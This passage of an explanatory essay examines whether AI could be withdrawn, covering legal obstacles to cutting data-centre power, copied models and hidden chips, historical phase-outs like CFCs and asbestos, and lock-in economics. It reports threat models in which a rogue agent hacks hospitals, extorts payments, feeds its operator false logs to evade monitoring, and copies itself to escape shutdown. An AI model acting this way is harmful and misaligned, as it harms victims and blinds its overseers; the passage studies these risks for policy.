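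Human control of upkeep could weaken long before robots replace everyone. As long as AI needs tens of millions of people, no small group could keep it running against everybody else's wishes. Cotra notes that if it needed only a few thousand, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would start to matter. One reader of Lee's newsletter objected that warehouse workers already follow a machine's instructions about what to pack. Another pointed out that anybody who earns money online can hire people in cities they will never visit. Lee replied that large secret projects would run into trouble, since a big factory needs permits and its workers would wonder what they were building. That is a good argument against the possibility of a hidden robot army, but it applies less well to ordinary maintenance, because technicians already look after data centres for a wage and few have any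 reason to ask what the models inside are doing.

### Cutting the power

Even if people control the electricity, officials may lack the authority to cut it off in time. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut power to an out-of-control AI system. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that American electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Officials might eventually get a court order, but a rogue system could use the delay to copy itself elsewhere.

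Colgan and colleagues describe six responses and put disconnection from the grid last because it is the most costly and least precise. Before that, the developer would try to detect the problem, cut off the system's network access and revoke its passwords, and shut down the model. If this failed, the data centre's operator could switch off the building, or the authorities could compel network companies to block its traffic.

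Colgan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which the early steps fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented hardware. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments it calls consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer cannot step in because its licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

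This legal gap matters most for moderate threats. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials might disregard the obstacles in a civilisational emergency. Congress could also change the law. A bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products, though it was still in committee when Hall wrote in September 2026. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

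Even a lawful order to the utility might not shut a data centre down. In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own backup power. Others now have a main supply that bypasses the grid. According to the AI Now Institute, which wants to prohibit such arrangements, data centres have turned to private gas and nuclear generation because local grids have struggled to meet demand. The utility can't cut off power from a private plant, but the plant still has an owner, a staff and a fuel supply. The government would have to win the operator's cooperation or send people onto the site.

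Suddenly disconnecting a data centre can also affect other customers on the grid. 404 Media reports that when one data centre disconnected from PJM, a grid that serves 67 million customers, the power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago. Anyone planning to switch off dozens of large sites would want to warn the grid operators first.

Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests a switch that would not depend on the power supply, so it would also work on chips supplied by a private power plant. Every data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities each minute. The switch would be easiest to build into new chips, but at the 9% failure rate assumed above, most older chips would still work five years later.

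These difficulties arise mainly in emergencies. If a legislature decided to phase AI out of some kind of work over two years, it would not have to shut the software down before it could escape. Courts would have time to hear objections, and most data-centre owners would presumably obey the law.

### Copies and hidden chips

Physical control is weakest over finished models, which need only a few chips to run. Colgan and colleagues point out that more sites could therefore run a dangerous system than could have produced it, and that these sites are smaller and harder to see. Barnett puts the parameters of the top open-weight models at about one terabyte, which would fit on a portable hard drive.

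Deleting a model does not solve the problem either. Ordinary training leaves many copies, because developers spread a model across different hardware and save versions along the way. Even a developer that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival government. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments would do much better to prevent the training of a catastrophically dangerous model than to try to contain it afterwards.

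Barnett also rates how hard it would be to reverse each way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. These ratings are one researcher's judgements. The ratings for hardware and copied models are as follows.

| What goes wrong | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|
| Someone defeats the monitoring of chips in known data centres | Reversible |
| Governments lose track of existing chips | Difficult |
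| Governments lose track of new chip production | Difficult |
| Developers learn to train models across many small clusters | Difficult |
| Better methods cut the computing needed for training | Almost impossible |
| Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases such a model | Almost impossible |

If monitoring fails at a known site, inspectors can still go there and, in the worst case, switch off the chips. Finding chips that smugglers or governments have hidden takes much more effort, but those chips still have a physical location. Barnett is more pessimistic about this in the text than in the ratings, and writes that very wide proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and states that expect a future ban might stockpile them. Published methods and copied models differ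 from chips because no inspector can collect every copy.

The extreme case is a dangerous AI that can copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a 2025 RAND study by Vermeer that explored emergency options, such as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the global internet. Barnett warns that even these might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding. They would also cut off hospitals, banks and water companies that had nothing to do with the AI, so they give people very little practical ability to act.

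### Reliance needs hardware on a large scale

Ending reliance on AI is easier for a government than containing a dangerous model. A single surviving copy of a dangerous model might be enough for a catastrophe, but widespread reliance requires a lot of hardware, because a few chips cannot handle customer enquiries for every bank in a country. Most of that hardware sits in large data centres that governments can find, inspect and switch off. Some firms would secretly keep running open-weight models on their own machines. But they would still have registered addresses, auditors and employees who might report them, and a few evasions would not keep a whole sector reliant on AI.

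Physical control could weaken if useful models become able to run on ordinary office computers, because more everyday work would then move to machines that nobody tracks. For now, control of power and hardware still lets people shut AI down, most reliably where it runs in large data centres and the authorities have time to act.

Physical control of power and hardware leaves open how disruptive a shutdown would be and whether anyone would choose one. *Un-unpluggability* treats being hard to unplug as a property a system has in relation to its surroundings. A system can be hard to unplug simply because of its role in society, even if it is neither clever nor hostile. Vermeer, who thinks a local switch is trivial to build, told Hall that people who had one would still lack the incentive to use it, because a shutdown would put them at a competitive disadvantage and disrupt their operations. An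 engineer could cut the power to office B's AI this afternoon, but the office would still have 1,000 new cases tomorrow morning and 30 people to handle them.

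## The view from history: technologies that societies gave up

Societies have closed working power stations, stopped making profitable chemicals and retired Concorde, which crossed the Atlantic in half the usual time. Some writers on AI cite such cases to argue that societies can reverse their adoption of a technology, and that people could give up AI, much as they gave up leaded petrol, if they found it more harmful than useful. These cases involve actual decisions and losses, whereas most claims about withdrawing from AI are forecasts.

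AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected many of the cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project covers occasions when somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall mainly on others. This excludes products that failed to sell.

### The argument against inevitability

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the belief that technology follows an inevitable path. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or stopped over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

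Progress can also stall when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace argues from this 11-year delay that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

Heninger (2023), in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, imagines telling someone in 1978 that no nuclear plant begun after that year would open in the United States until 2023. That person might expect a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. In 1973 the government forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but regulators repeatedly tightened the rules until new plants cost too much to build. Nuclear power levelled off at about 20% of electricity, and the economy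 kept growing through other industries.

Heninger's example is good evidence that a country can stop a technology from expanding without wrecking everything else. It is weaker evidence that a country can give up a technology it already uses, because the United States kept its existing reactors. The equivalent for AI would be to halt new models and keep using the existing ones.

### Six cases

The six cases below all involve technologies that were already in use, although the Japanese one is disputed.

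| Technology | Peak use | Who decided, and why | Substitute | From decision to completion | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Germany | About 30% of electricity, around 2000 | Federal government, after the Fukushima accident | Renewables, coal, gas, imports | 12 years (2011–2023) | None |
| CFCs | About 1 million tonnes a year, late 1980s | Governments by treaty, to protect the ozone layer | Other coolants and propellants | 23 years (1987–2010) | Illegal production in the 2010s |
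| Leaded petrol | Nearly all American petrol, around 1970 | National governments, for cleaner exhausts and public health | Better refining, other additives | 23 years in the US (1973–1996); last country 2021 | None for cars; small aircraft never stopped |
| Asbestos in Canada | World use of nearly 5 million tonnes a year, late 1970s | Federal government, because it causes cancer | Other fibres and insulation | 2 years (2016–2018), after decades of delay | None in Canada; other countries never stopped |
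| Concorde | 14 aircraft in airline service | Two airlines, because of falling income and rising costs | Slower jets | 6 months (2003) | None so far |
| Firearms in Japan | Many thousands in armies, around 1600 | The shogunate, to keep control | Swords, and a long peace | Decades | Rapid rearmament after 1853 |

Germany twice decided to give up nuclear power. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a slow exit in 2000, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. A few months later, in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, and huge protests followed in Germany. Merkel ordered eight reactors to close immediately. All eight were fully operable, according to *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet. The other nine had until 2022, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine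 delayed the last closures until April 2023.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants cost $1.6 billion a year in running costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, from avoided waste and accident risk, was worth about $0.2 billion a year. On those figures, the exit did more harm than good, but it still shows that a rich democracy can remove a large technology when it wants to, even at a loss. However, $3.4 billion is only about a thousandth of Germany's annual output, so the case is weak evidence of whether a country would accept a loss that most people noticed.

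Japan got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and by May 2012 it had no reactor running. Utilities burned more imported gas and oil in power stations they already owned, and the government asked people to use less electricity. In the terms used for AI, Japan could withdraw in 14 months because it had kept a fallback. It has since restarted some of its reactors.

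### CFCs and leaded petrol

The end of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, is the nearest thing to a planned worldwide withdrawal of a technology. Manufacturers used these gases to cool refrigerators, power spray cans and make foam. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

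The Montreal Protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs over roughly a decade, and governments tightened it as manufacturers found alternatives. Rich countries had to stop almost all production by 1996, and developing countries, which received help from a shared fund, had until 2010. DuPont, the largest producer, could sell the replacements. Households still had refrigerators, and most never knew which gas was in them.

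Even so, the withdrawal from CFCs was untidy. One family of replacements, the HFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those as well. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Scientists detected the cheating by sampling the air, a method that would not detect an AI model running on a private server.

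Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to stop engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Lead damages children's brains, but the first big push against it in the United States came more because it ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers were about to fit to clean up exhaust fumes. From the mid-1970s most new American cars needed unleaded petrol, and demand for leaded petrol shrank as people scrapped their old cars. The government banned leaded petrol for road vehicles only in 1996, when few drivers still needed it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

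An article in Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, draws lessons from the end of leaded petrol for giving up coal. Lead was easier to give up because refiners took one additive out of a fuel, and drivers kept their cars and filling stations. In South Africa, the article notes, more than 100,000 workers rely on the national power utility for their jobs, and many worry about what will happen to them.

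### Asbestos and the people who mined it

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and causes cancer. In *The political economy of actively phasing out harmful industries*, McDowall (2022) describes how Quebec kept mining it long after the danger was clear. The largest mine's owner knew of the health risks by 1920 and hid them. People in the town of Asbestos knew by 1949 that the mine was making them ill, but most accepted this in return for wages and a way of life they were proud of. Miners often refused to wear their respirators, and in 1997 four of them ran the Paris marathon to show how healthy they were.

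Use in rich countries fell from the 1970s. The mine's owner went bankrupt in 1983, and the provincial government took over the mine. The following year, Canadian governments, mining companies and the miners' union set up a lobby group to protect sales abroad, particularly in poorer countries. By then the industry supported only two small communities, but politicians in Ottawa were wary of interfering in Quebec.

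Opinion in Quebec shifted around 2010, when campaigners showed what exported asbestos was doing to people in India. The last mine stopped work in 2011, and a new provincial government withdrew public support for the industry in 2012. Canada announced a ban in 2016, which took effect in 2018. Other countries still use more than a million tonnes a year, and a lot of old asbestos remains in Canadian buildings.

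McDowall compares Quebec's asbestos mining with tobacco farming in the south-eastern United States. The American government phased out its support for growers with ten years of payments, which gave them time to change crops. In one survey, 73% of tobacco farmers said they would accept higher cigarette taxes if the money helped them leave tobacco. Quebec offered its mining towns $50 million to attract other industries, but only after the mining had ended. Two small towns had helped delay a ban on asbestos for decades, although most Canadians had no stake in it. Many more people already depend on AI for their income.

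### Concorde and the gun

Concorde carried about 100 passengers from London or Paris to New York in around three and a half hours. Only 14 ever flew for airlines, partly because its sonic boom led countries to ban it from flying supersonically over land. A crash near Paris killed 113 people in July 2000. Concorde returned to service in November 2001, but too few passengers came back and maintenance was becoming more expensive. In April 2003 British Airways and Air France announced its retirement, and the last commercial flight landed that October.

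People often cite Concorde as proof that technology can go backwards, and it does show that a valued capability can vanish for more than 20 years. But airlines retired it more because it failed commercially than out of restraint. Withdrawing it was easy because the fallback was already operating at full scale, with the same airlines carrying most of their passengers in slower jets.

Japan's retreat from firearms is the most dramatic and least certain case. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and local smiths were soon making them in large numbers for the civil wars. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, told the story in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and that Japan eventually lost the technology. Historians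 dispute how far this went. The shoguns did restrict guns, but regional lords kept stocks of them and farmers used them against animals that ate their crops. Two centuries of peace also left armies with little use for new weapons. Japan probably never gave up guns, but let its military technology fall behind.

Dafoe uses Japan's case against the historical argument. Technology opens a door, Dafoe says, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Japan's choice lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone. In 1853 an American fleet under Commodore Perry arrived with steamships and modern cannon to make Japan open its ports. Japan could not resist, and within a few decades it had rebuilt its army and industry on Western lines.

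That fits Japan well, but it fits Germany badly because nobody forced Germany to keep its reactors, although France kept its own. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in modern times. A country can go without a technology for a long time if the only result is more expensive electricity. It is less free to do so if a rival could use the technology to defeat it, and governments increasingly see AI that way.

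### Refusing a technology before anyone relies on it

Many of the best-known examples of restraint concern technologies that hardly anybody had used. Scientists know how to edit a human embryo's genes so that the changes pass to later generations, but most countries with a policy on this prohibit it. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited babies, researchers around the world condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Grace points out that countries have held back without any explicit agreement, although each might have gained an advantage by going ahead.

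Governments have refused weapons too. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, writes that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This is a difficulty for Dafoe's view, since few technologies offer a greater military advantage. However, some of those states could rely on an ally's weapons.

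Refusing a new technology is easier than withdrawing one already in use because nobody loses anything they already have. When a country bans heritable gene editing, no hospital closes and no patient gives up a treatment. A reader commenting on Grace's later essay *We can prevent progress* draws a similar distinction, finding many cases of people accepting missed opportunities and fewer, though still many, of people accepting damage to the existing economy. There are therefore more precedents for stopping a future AI system than for removing the systems that offices use today.

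A refusal that depends on a norm in a small research community can also weaken quickly when one respected member speaks against it. Scientists long avoided research on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Nobody has yet deployed the technology on a large scale.

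### Failed bans and forgotten successes

Anyone who looks for abandoned technologies will find some, but a list of them cannot show how often attempts to abandon a technology succeed. That would require a count of all the attempts, which no one has made. Suppose researchers find 20 technologies that governments managed to withdraw. The success rate would be 80% if governments had seriously tried 25 times, but 10% if they had tried 200 times.

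One commenter on Heninger's essay complained that it left out failed bans, and suggested that these tend to involve things people can make cheaply and in secret. The United States, for example, banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, after years of smuggling and illegal distilling. A copied AI model is closer to a hidden still than to a nuclear reactor in this respect, although AI that serves a whole bank is harder to hide.

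Maas thinks people more often underestimate than overestimate how common restraint was, because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones that states considered but never built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. This is persuasive about technologies that nobody built, but less so about those in wide use, because their disappearance closes factories and puts people out of work, and somebody usually records it. The forgotten cases would therefore mostly be refusals to build a technology, and would add few examples of giving up one already in use.

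Governments are most likely to give up a technology when they would lose little by doing so, so the completed cases probably understate the losses from a typical withdrawal. Some cases may not be examples of restraint. The Verfassungsblog essay attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the idea that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor. Maas has compiled a longer list of possible cases, with a personal rating of how far each applies to advanced AI, and describes it as work in progress.

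Few cases have been studied closely. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated: nuclear power, cooling the planet, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Of these, only nuclear power was in wide use when people turned against it. The list also includes CFCs, which the group has not investigated.

### Substitutes

In almost every case, people who gave up a technology found another way to get what it had provided. Germans still had electricity, Americans still drove and Canadians still insulated their houses. Japan is the partial exception, because peace reduced the need for guns as well as the supply.

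Rinscheid and colleagues (2021), in *Phase out in sustainability transitions*, observe that phase-out policies tend to focus on replacing one part of a system, such as a technology, a substance or a practice like dumping waste at sea, and they see this narrow focus as a problem. Most of the precedents for withdrawing AI therefore involve changing a single component, while taking AI out of an office where it drafts the letters, checks the claims and plans the rota would change much more.

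Substitutes also help explain how long withdrawal took. Concorde's passengers could move to other flights the same day, and Japan had spare power stations. Withdrawal took much longer where industry had to develop a substitute or build enough of it. Old equipment added to the delay, since millions of people owned refrigerators containing CFCs and cars that ran on leaded petrol. Equipment would delay the withdrawal of AI less, because most users reach it over the internet and a supplier can cut them all off at once. Finding people or software to do the work would take longer.

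Maas gives further reasons for caution about AI. Past technologies were easier to restrain when they needed years of development before they earned anything, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. AI already earns money at every stage and has many developers. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds that much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the public as cleaner air, which no utility could charge for. An AI company can charge its customers directly, so it has more reason to fight a ban. The essay also notes that inspectors can easily recognise a half-built reactor, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine.

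Heninger replies that AI has its own weak points in its concentrated chip supply and the computing that training requires. Heninger also argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing a finished technology from spreading, because later users can copy designs that already work. That supports a halt to new models, but it also suggests that existing ones would be harder to withdraw.

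### Has anyone given up a general-purpose technology?

No country seems to have chosen to give up a general-purpose technology that was still useful and had no better replacement. Factories and railways stopped using steam engines because electricity and diesel did the same work at lower cost. In late antiquity, people across much of the Middle East and North Africa stopped using carts, and pack animals carried most goods there for more than a thousand years. Camels were cheaper than carts and did not need good roads. Traders and farmers made the change through many separate decisions over several centuries, and the region kept the wheel for other uses, such as pottery and milling.

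The Old Order Amish of North America come closer to giving up technology by choice. Most of their communities refuse to connect their homes to the electricity grid, and some banned telephones from the house after members had installed them. Each community decides which devices would weaken family and church life, and reviews its rules from time to time. They have done this for about a century. But they mostly refused electricity before they had come to depend on it. They can also still go to a modern hospital or sell furniture to customers who arrive by car, and a whole country could not rely on its neighbours in the same way.

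No country has withdrawn a general-purpose technology from its whole economy, but this is weaker evidence against reversibility than it looks, because few people have wanted to. The benefits of electricity, for example, plainly exceed its harms. If such a technology turned out to be very dangerous, a government would have a motive to withdraw it that no earlier government has had. The lack of a precedent therefore doesn't show that withdrawal is impossible, but people who say AI could be withdrawn from a whole economy have no similar success to cite.

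### Dropping AI one use at a time

Defenders of reversibility can reply that AI is many applications, and people can drop any one of them without giving up the rest, as some companies have already done with products that disappointed them. A hospital might stop using AI to read scans but keep using it to type up notes. Work taken away from AI could go back to older software or to people.

The historical cases fit this reply fairly well. CFCs and leaded petrol were products of the chemical industry, which is very widespread. Governments removed those products and kept the industry because the harm came from particular substances. If the harm from AI comes from particular uses, such as deciding who gets welfare payments, governments can deal with it in the same way. They could set a date for ending those uses, pay for the changeover and let each office restore its old procedure before it stops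 using the AI.

The reply works less well when the models themselves are the danger. If all the most capable models shared a serious fault, the hospital and every other hospital would lose their scan readers and note takers at the same time. A use that was easy to drop on its own could become hard to drop when thousands of organisations needed the same substitutes in the same month.

The substitutes for a technology also change over time, and those for AI may get worse. Chemical companies had better and cheaper replacements for CFCs in 1996 than in 1987, so governments gained something by waiting. An office that adopts AI, by contrast, gradually loses its experienced staff, and its old software may stop working. A slow withdrawal could use these substitutes if it started early, but might have to rebuild them first if it started late.

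Leaded petrol fell out of use because new cars could not use it, and governments could apply the same method to AI. A health service could require every new system it buys to work with the AI switched off, even if more slowly, and replace its older systems as their contracts ran out. No one would have to give up AI, but after some years most of the service could run without it.

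## Forecasts that AI will soon be too costly to withdraw

A health service that required every system to work without AI would be paying for a fallback it hoped never to use. Writers who expect withdrawal to become unaffordable doubt that many organisations would keep paying for a fallback, because rivals without one can charge less. They expect each organisation that gives up its fallback to increase the pressure on the rest, until none could stop using AI without going out of business. Economists studied such processes decades before anyone applied them to AI.

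### How a technology becomes locked in

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) modelled people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Adoption can help a technology because its makers learn from experience, or because people find it convenient to use what their colleagues and customers use. Arthur found that chance events can lock an economy into one technology, that this technology may not be the better one, and that standard taxes and subsidies may not undo the result.

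Suppose a newcomer values AI at 8 on its own merits, and values the alternative, doing the work with people and older software, at 10. Every existing user adds 0.1 to the value of the path that user has taken. If *a* people use AI and *h* people use the alternative, the newcomer chooses AI when

8 + 0.1*a* > 10 + 0.1*h*,

which is the same as *a* − *h* > 20. Once AI is more than 20 users ahead, even people who like the alternative better choose AI, and each of them widens the lead.

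AI can get that far ahead by luck. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, assumes that two equally large groups with opposite preferences arrive in random order. Here, half the newcomers would value AI at 10 and the alternative at 8, and the other half would value them the other way round. Each newcomer is then equally likely to move the lead one user in either direction, until one option is more than 20 users ahead and everyone who arrives later chooses it. Each option wins half the time, after an average of 441 arrivals.

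The longer a government waits, the more it has to spend to change the outcome. When AI leads by 30 users, a subsidy of just over 1 per newcomer would bring people back to the alternative. The subsidy would have to be more than 8 at a lead of 100, and more than 98 at a lead of 1,000.

In Arthur's model, adopters keep their first choice, so the model needs a small change to cover withdrawal. Suppose 1,000 people use AI, all of them would prefer the alternative on its merits, and each benefits when others make the same choice. Each person gets 8 from AI itself and 100 from the others using it, for a total of 108. If they all moved to the alternative, each would get 110, but nobody wants to go first because a person who moved alone would get only about 10.

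A government could break this deadlock by moving 491 people to the alternative, which would then be worth slightly more than AI (59.1 against 58.9). The others would follow, but until they did, everyone would get about 59 instead of 108. If these are yearly values and the changeover takes a year, the eventual gain of 2 a year would take about 25 years to make up for the loss. People would accept that only if AI had turned out much worse than they expected when they adopted it.

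The example may understate the difficulty of withdrawing, because it keeps the alternative's worth at 10 even after the people who could do the work have retired or forgotten how. It may also overstate the difficulty, since not every technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because good dam sites run out, and Arthur found that technologies of that kind tend to share the market. AI may be partly like this, as its users compete for scarce chips and grid connections. None of the forecasts discussed below estimates how much each extra user adds to AI's value for the others, so the 0.1 is only illustrative.

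### How often lock-in does harm

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that harmful lock-in is rarer than Arthur's model suggests. They accept that early choices often last, and that people sometimes learn too late that another choice would have been better. But they doubt that people stay on a worse path when they know of a better one that would repay the cost of switching, because someone would have to know about the better path and fail to profit from it. For example, the owner of a better technology could sell it below cost to early users and recover the money once it became popular.

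They also dispute the standard examples. The QWERTY keyboard became the textbook case of lock-in partly because tests found the rival Dvorak layout to be far faster. Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* reports that Liebowitz and Margolis showed those tests were dubious and cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. An office would not recover the cost of retraining its typists from so small an advantage.

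Britain's coal wagons are a better example of harm. They remained small and old-fashioned until the mid-twentieth century, and Puffert cites research finding that larger ones would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But mines owned many of the wagons, the rules made it expensive for railways to refuse them, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old ones had gone. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalised both industries. North American railways did better. They had six track widths in common use by the 1870s, but moved quickly to a single standard once long-distance traffic grew.

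Puffert replies that people usually cannot foresee how a new technology will turn out, so they cannot steer towards the best path. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, adds that the obstacle to leaving a technology is often the cost of getting everybody to switch together. David thinks the largest losses are likely to come from technologies deeply embedded in activities throughout the economy. David also says that an outside shock can end lock-in. In American telecommunications, for example, the arrival of microwave transmission in the 1950s undermined the old system of regulation and eventually led to the break-up of the telephone monopoly AT&T.

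Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case about keyboards, but their objection offers little reassurance about AI. They agree that people often make choices they later regret, and adopting AI in good faith, then discovering a serious danger ten years later, would be one of them. They would not call it a market failure, because nobody knew better at the time, but society would still have to pay for the withdrawal. Their remedy, subsidising early users, also favours AI. An AI company can afford to lose money on early users because it owns the product they will later pay for, but nobody owns the practice of doing the work with trained people, so nobody would profit from subsidising it.

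Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies Arthur's idea to delegating work to AI. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best individually and all end up worse off. People who each delegate sensibly can together weaken the standards of knowledge they share. Institutions can improve the outcome by setting norms for how people use AI. The result is theoretical, and it concerns the quality of shared knowledge more than how hard it would be to stop using AI.

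### The rising price of the off switch

According to *W. Brian Arthur*, a page on Arthur's own site, Eric Schmidt said as chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas." Schmidt later ran Google and co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which describes a process similar to the one in Arthur's theory, but across a whole economy.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that competition will make firms dependent on AI. They expect automation to hit entire sectors at once, and managers who refuse to let AI guide their decisions to fall behind those who accept it. In their forecast, AI first writes emails and handles routine administration, then runs complex projects, then departments, and later supply chains too large for any person to oversee. As AI speeds up business, firms need more AI to keep up, which the paper calls "self-reinforcing dependence".

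The next stage is "irreversible entanglement", when people's livelihoods depend on automated processes that nobody can easily unwind. The paper compares AI to the power grid, which a country cannot switch off without immense harm. Switching off AI likewise becomes more and more harmful, and armed forces that have built it into their defences cannot remove it without exposing the country to its rivals. This happens through many small choices that each save time or money, not through any single decision, and together they leave people with a marginal role in their own economy.

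The step about speed is plausible, and the invented offices show why it matters. Office B had 30 workers and handled 1,000 cases a day with AI. Suppose applicants also start using AI, which makes applying so easy that the office receives 2,000 cases a day. To cope without AI, it would need 200 workers instead of 100. Hiring the additional 170 at ten a month would take 17 months, and the backlog would reach 459,000 cases instead of 84,000. Doubling the workload would therefore make the backlog from withdrawing AI more than five times as large.

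But how hard it is to withdraw AI depends partly on who else withdraws it. If the applicants lost their AI on the same day as the office, many of the extra applications would presumably stop coming. A bank that needs fast AI only because other banks have it would need it less if they all gave it up. A general withdrawal would remove some of the dependence that competition creates, although everyone would then be hiring at the same time. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not separate these effects, and it gives no figures for any stage of the sequence. It describes how dependence could grow but does not show that withdrawal has started to become harder.

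### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work to run. If AI can do that work, the systems could keep running well while responding less and less to what people want.

They start with the economy, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output. They estimate that around 60% of output has gone to pay for work for more than a century. Most people can buy things because somebody needs their labour, but several pressures could change this. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to firms that let AI decide. Companies can copy an AI model cheaply, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they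 hire people, but face few comparable rules when they use AI.

Another of these pressures, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment", can weaken the fallback before AI is good enough to replace it. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it, and firms have less reason to teach it. A student might decide not to train as a translator because AI may be able to do the job in five years. If enough students did the same, the supply of translators would shrink even if AI then fell short of expectations.

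Rising incomes may hide the change. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. They also describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich in absolute terms but have less and less influence over the economy. In either case, voters might see little reason to restrict AI when doing so would be easiest.

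In culture, the pressure to keep using AI comes from other users. AI can offer cheap companionship, teaching and entertainment, and if enough conversation passes through AI, a person who avoids it will miss much of what others are talking about. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to how people already need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

Their argument about the state rests on what governments need from citizens, chiefly taxes and service as officials, police and soldiers. They draw on research into "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could become less accountable too. If it also had AI to watch for unrest and automated forces to deal with it, protest would lose much of its power. The oil comparison is evidence that a government's sources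 of income affect how it behaves, but it doesn't settle the matter, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one of these systems might not correct another. If AI destroyed wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. AI companies could also use their wealth to influence public opinion and the law.

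Whether AI can be withdrawn also depends on how much influence the people who want to withdraw it have, which a calculation of costs leaves out. People who want to remove a technology can strike, refuse to buy it, vote against it or disobey orders to defend it. All of these work because somebody needs their labour, money or cooperation. A strike by workers whose jobs AI can already do costs their employer very little. So society might still have the physical means and the money to withdraw AI when the people who want to withdraw it no longer have any influence over the decision.

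The argument's weakest assumption is about how capable AI will become. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI may come to do almost all mental work better and more cheaply than people. If AI stopped well short of that, employers and states would still need people, who would keep much of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues also say little about how the public would respond, which is Jedlička's main complaint. However, evidence that firms are adopting AI slowly would not refute their argument, because it is about gradual change.

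### Dependence without a scheming machine

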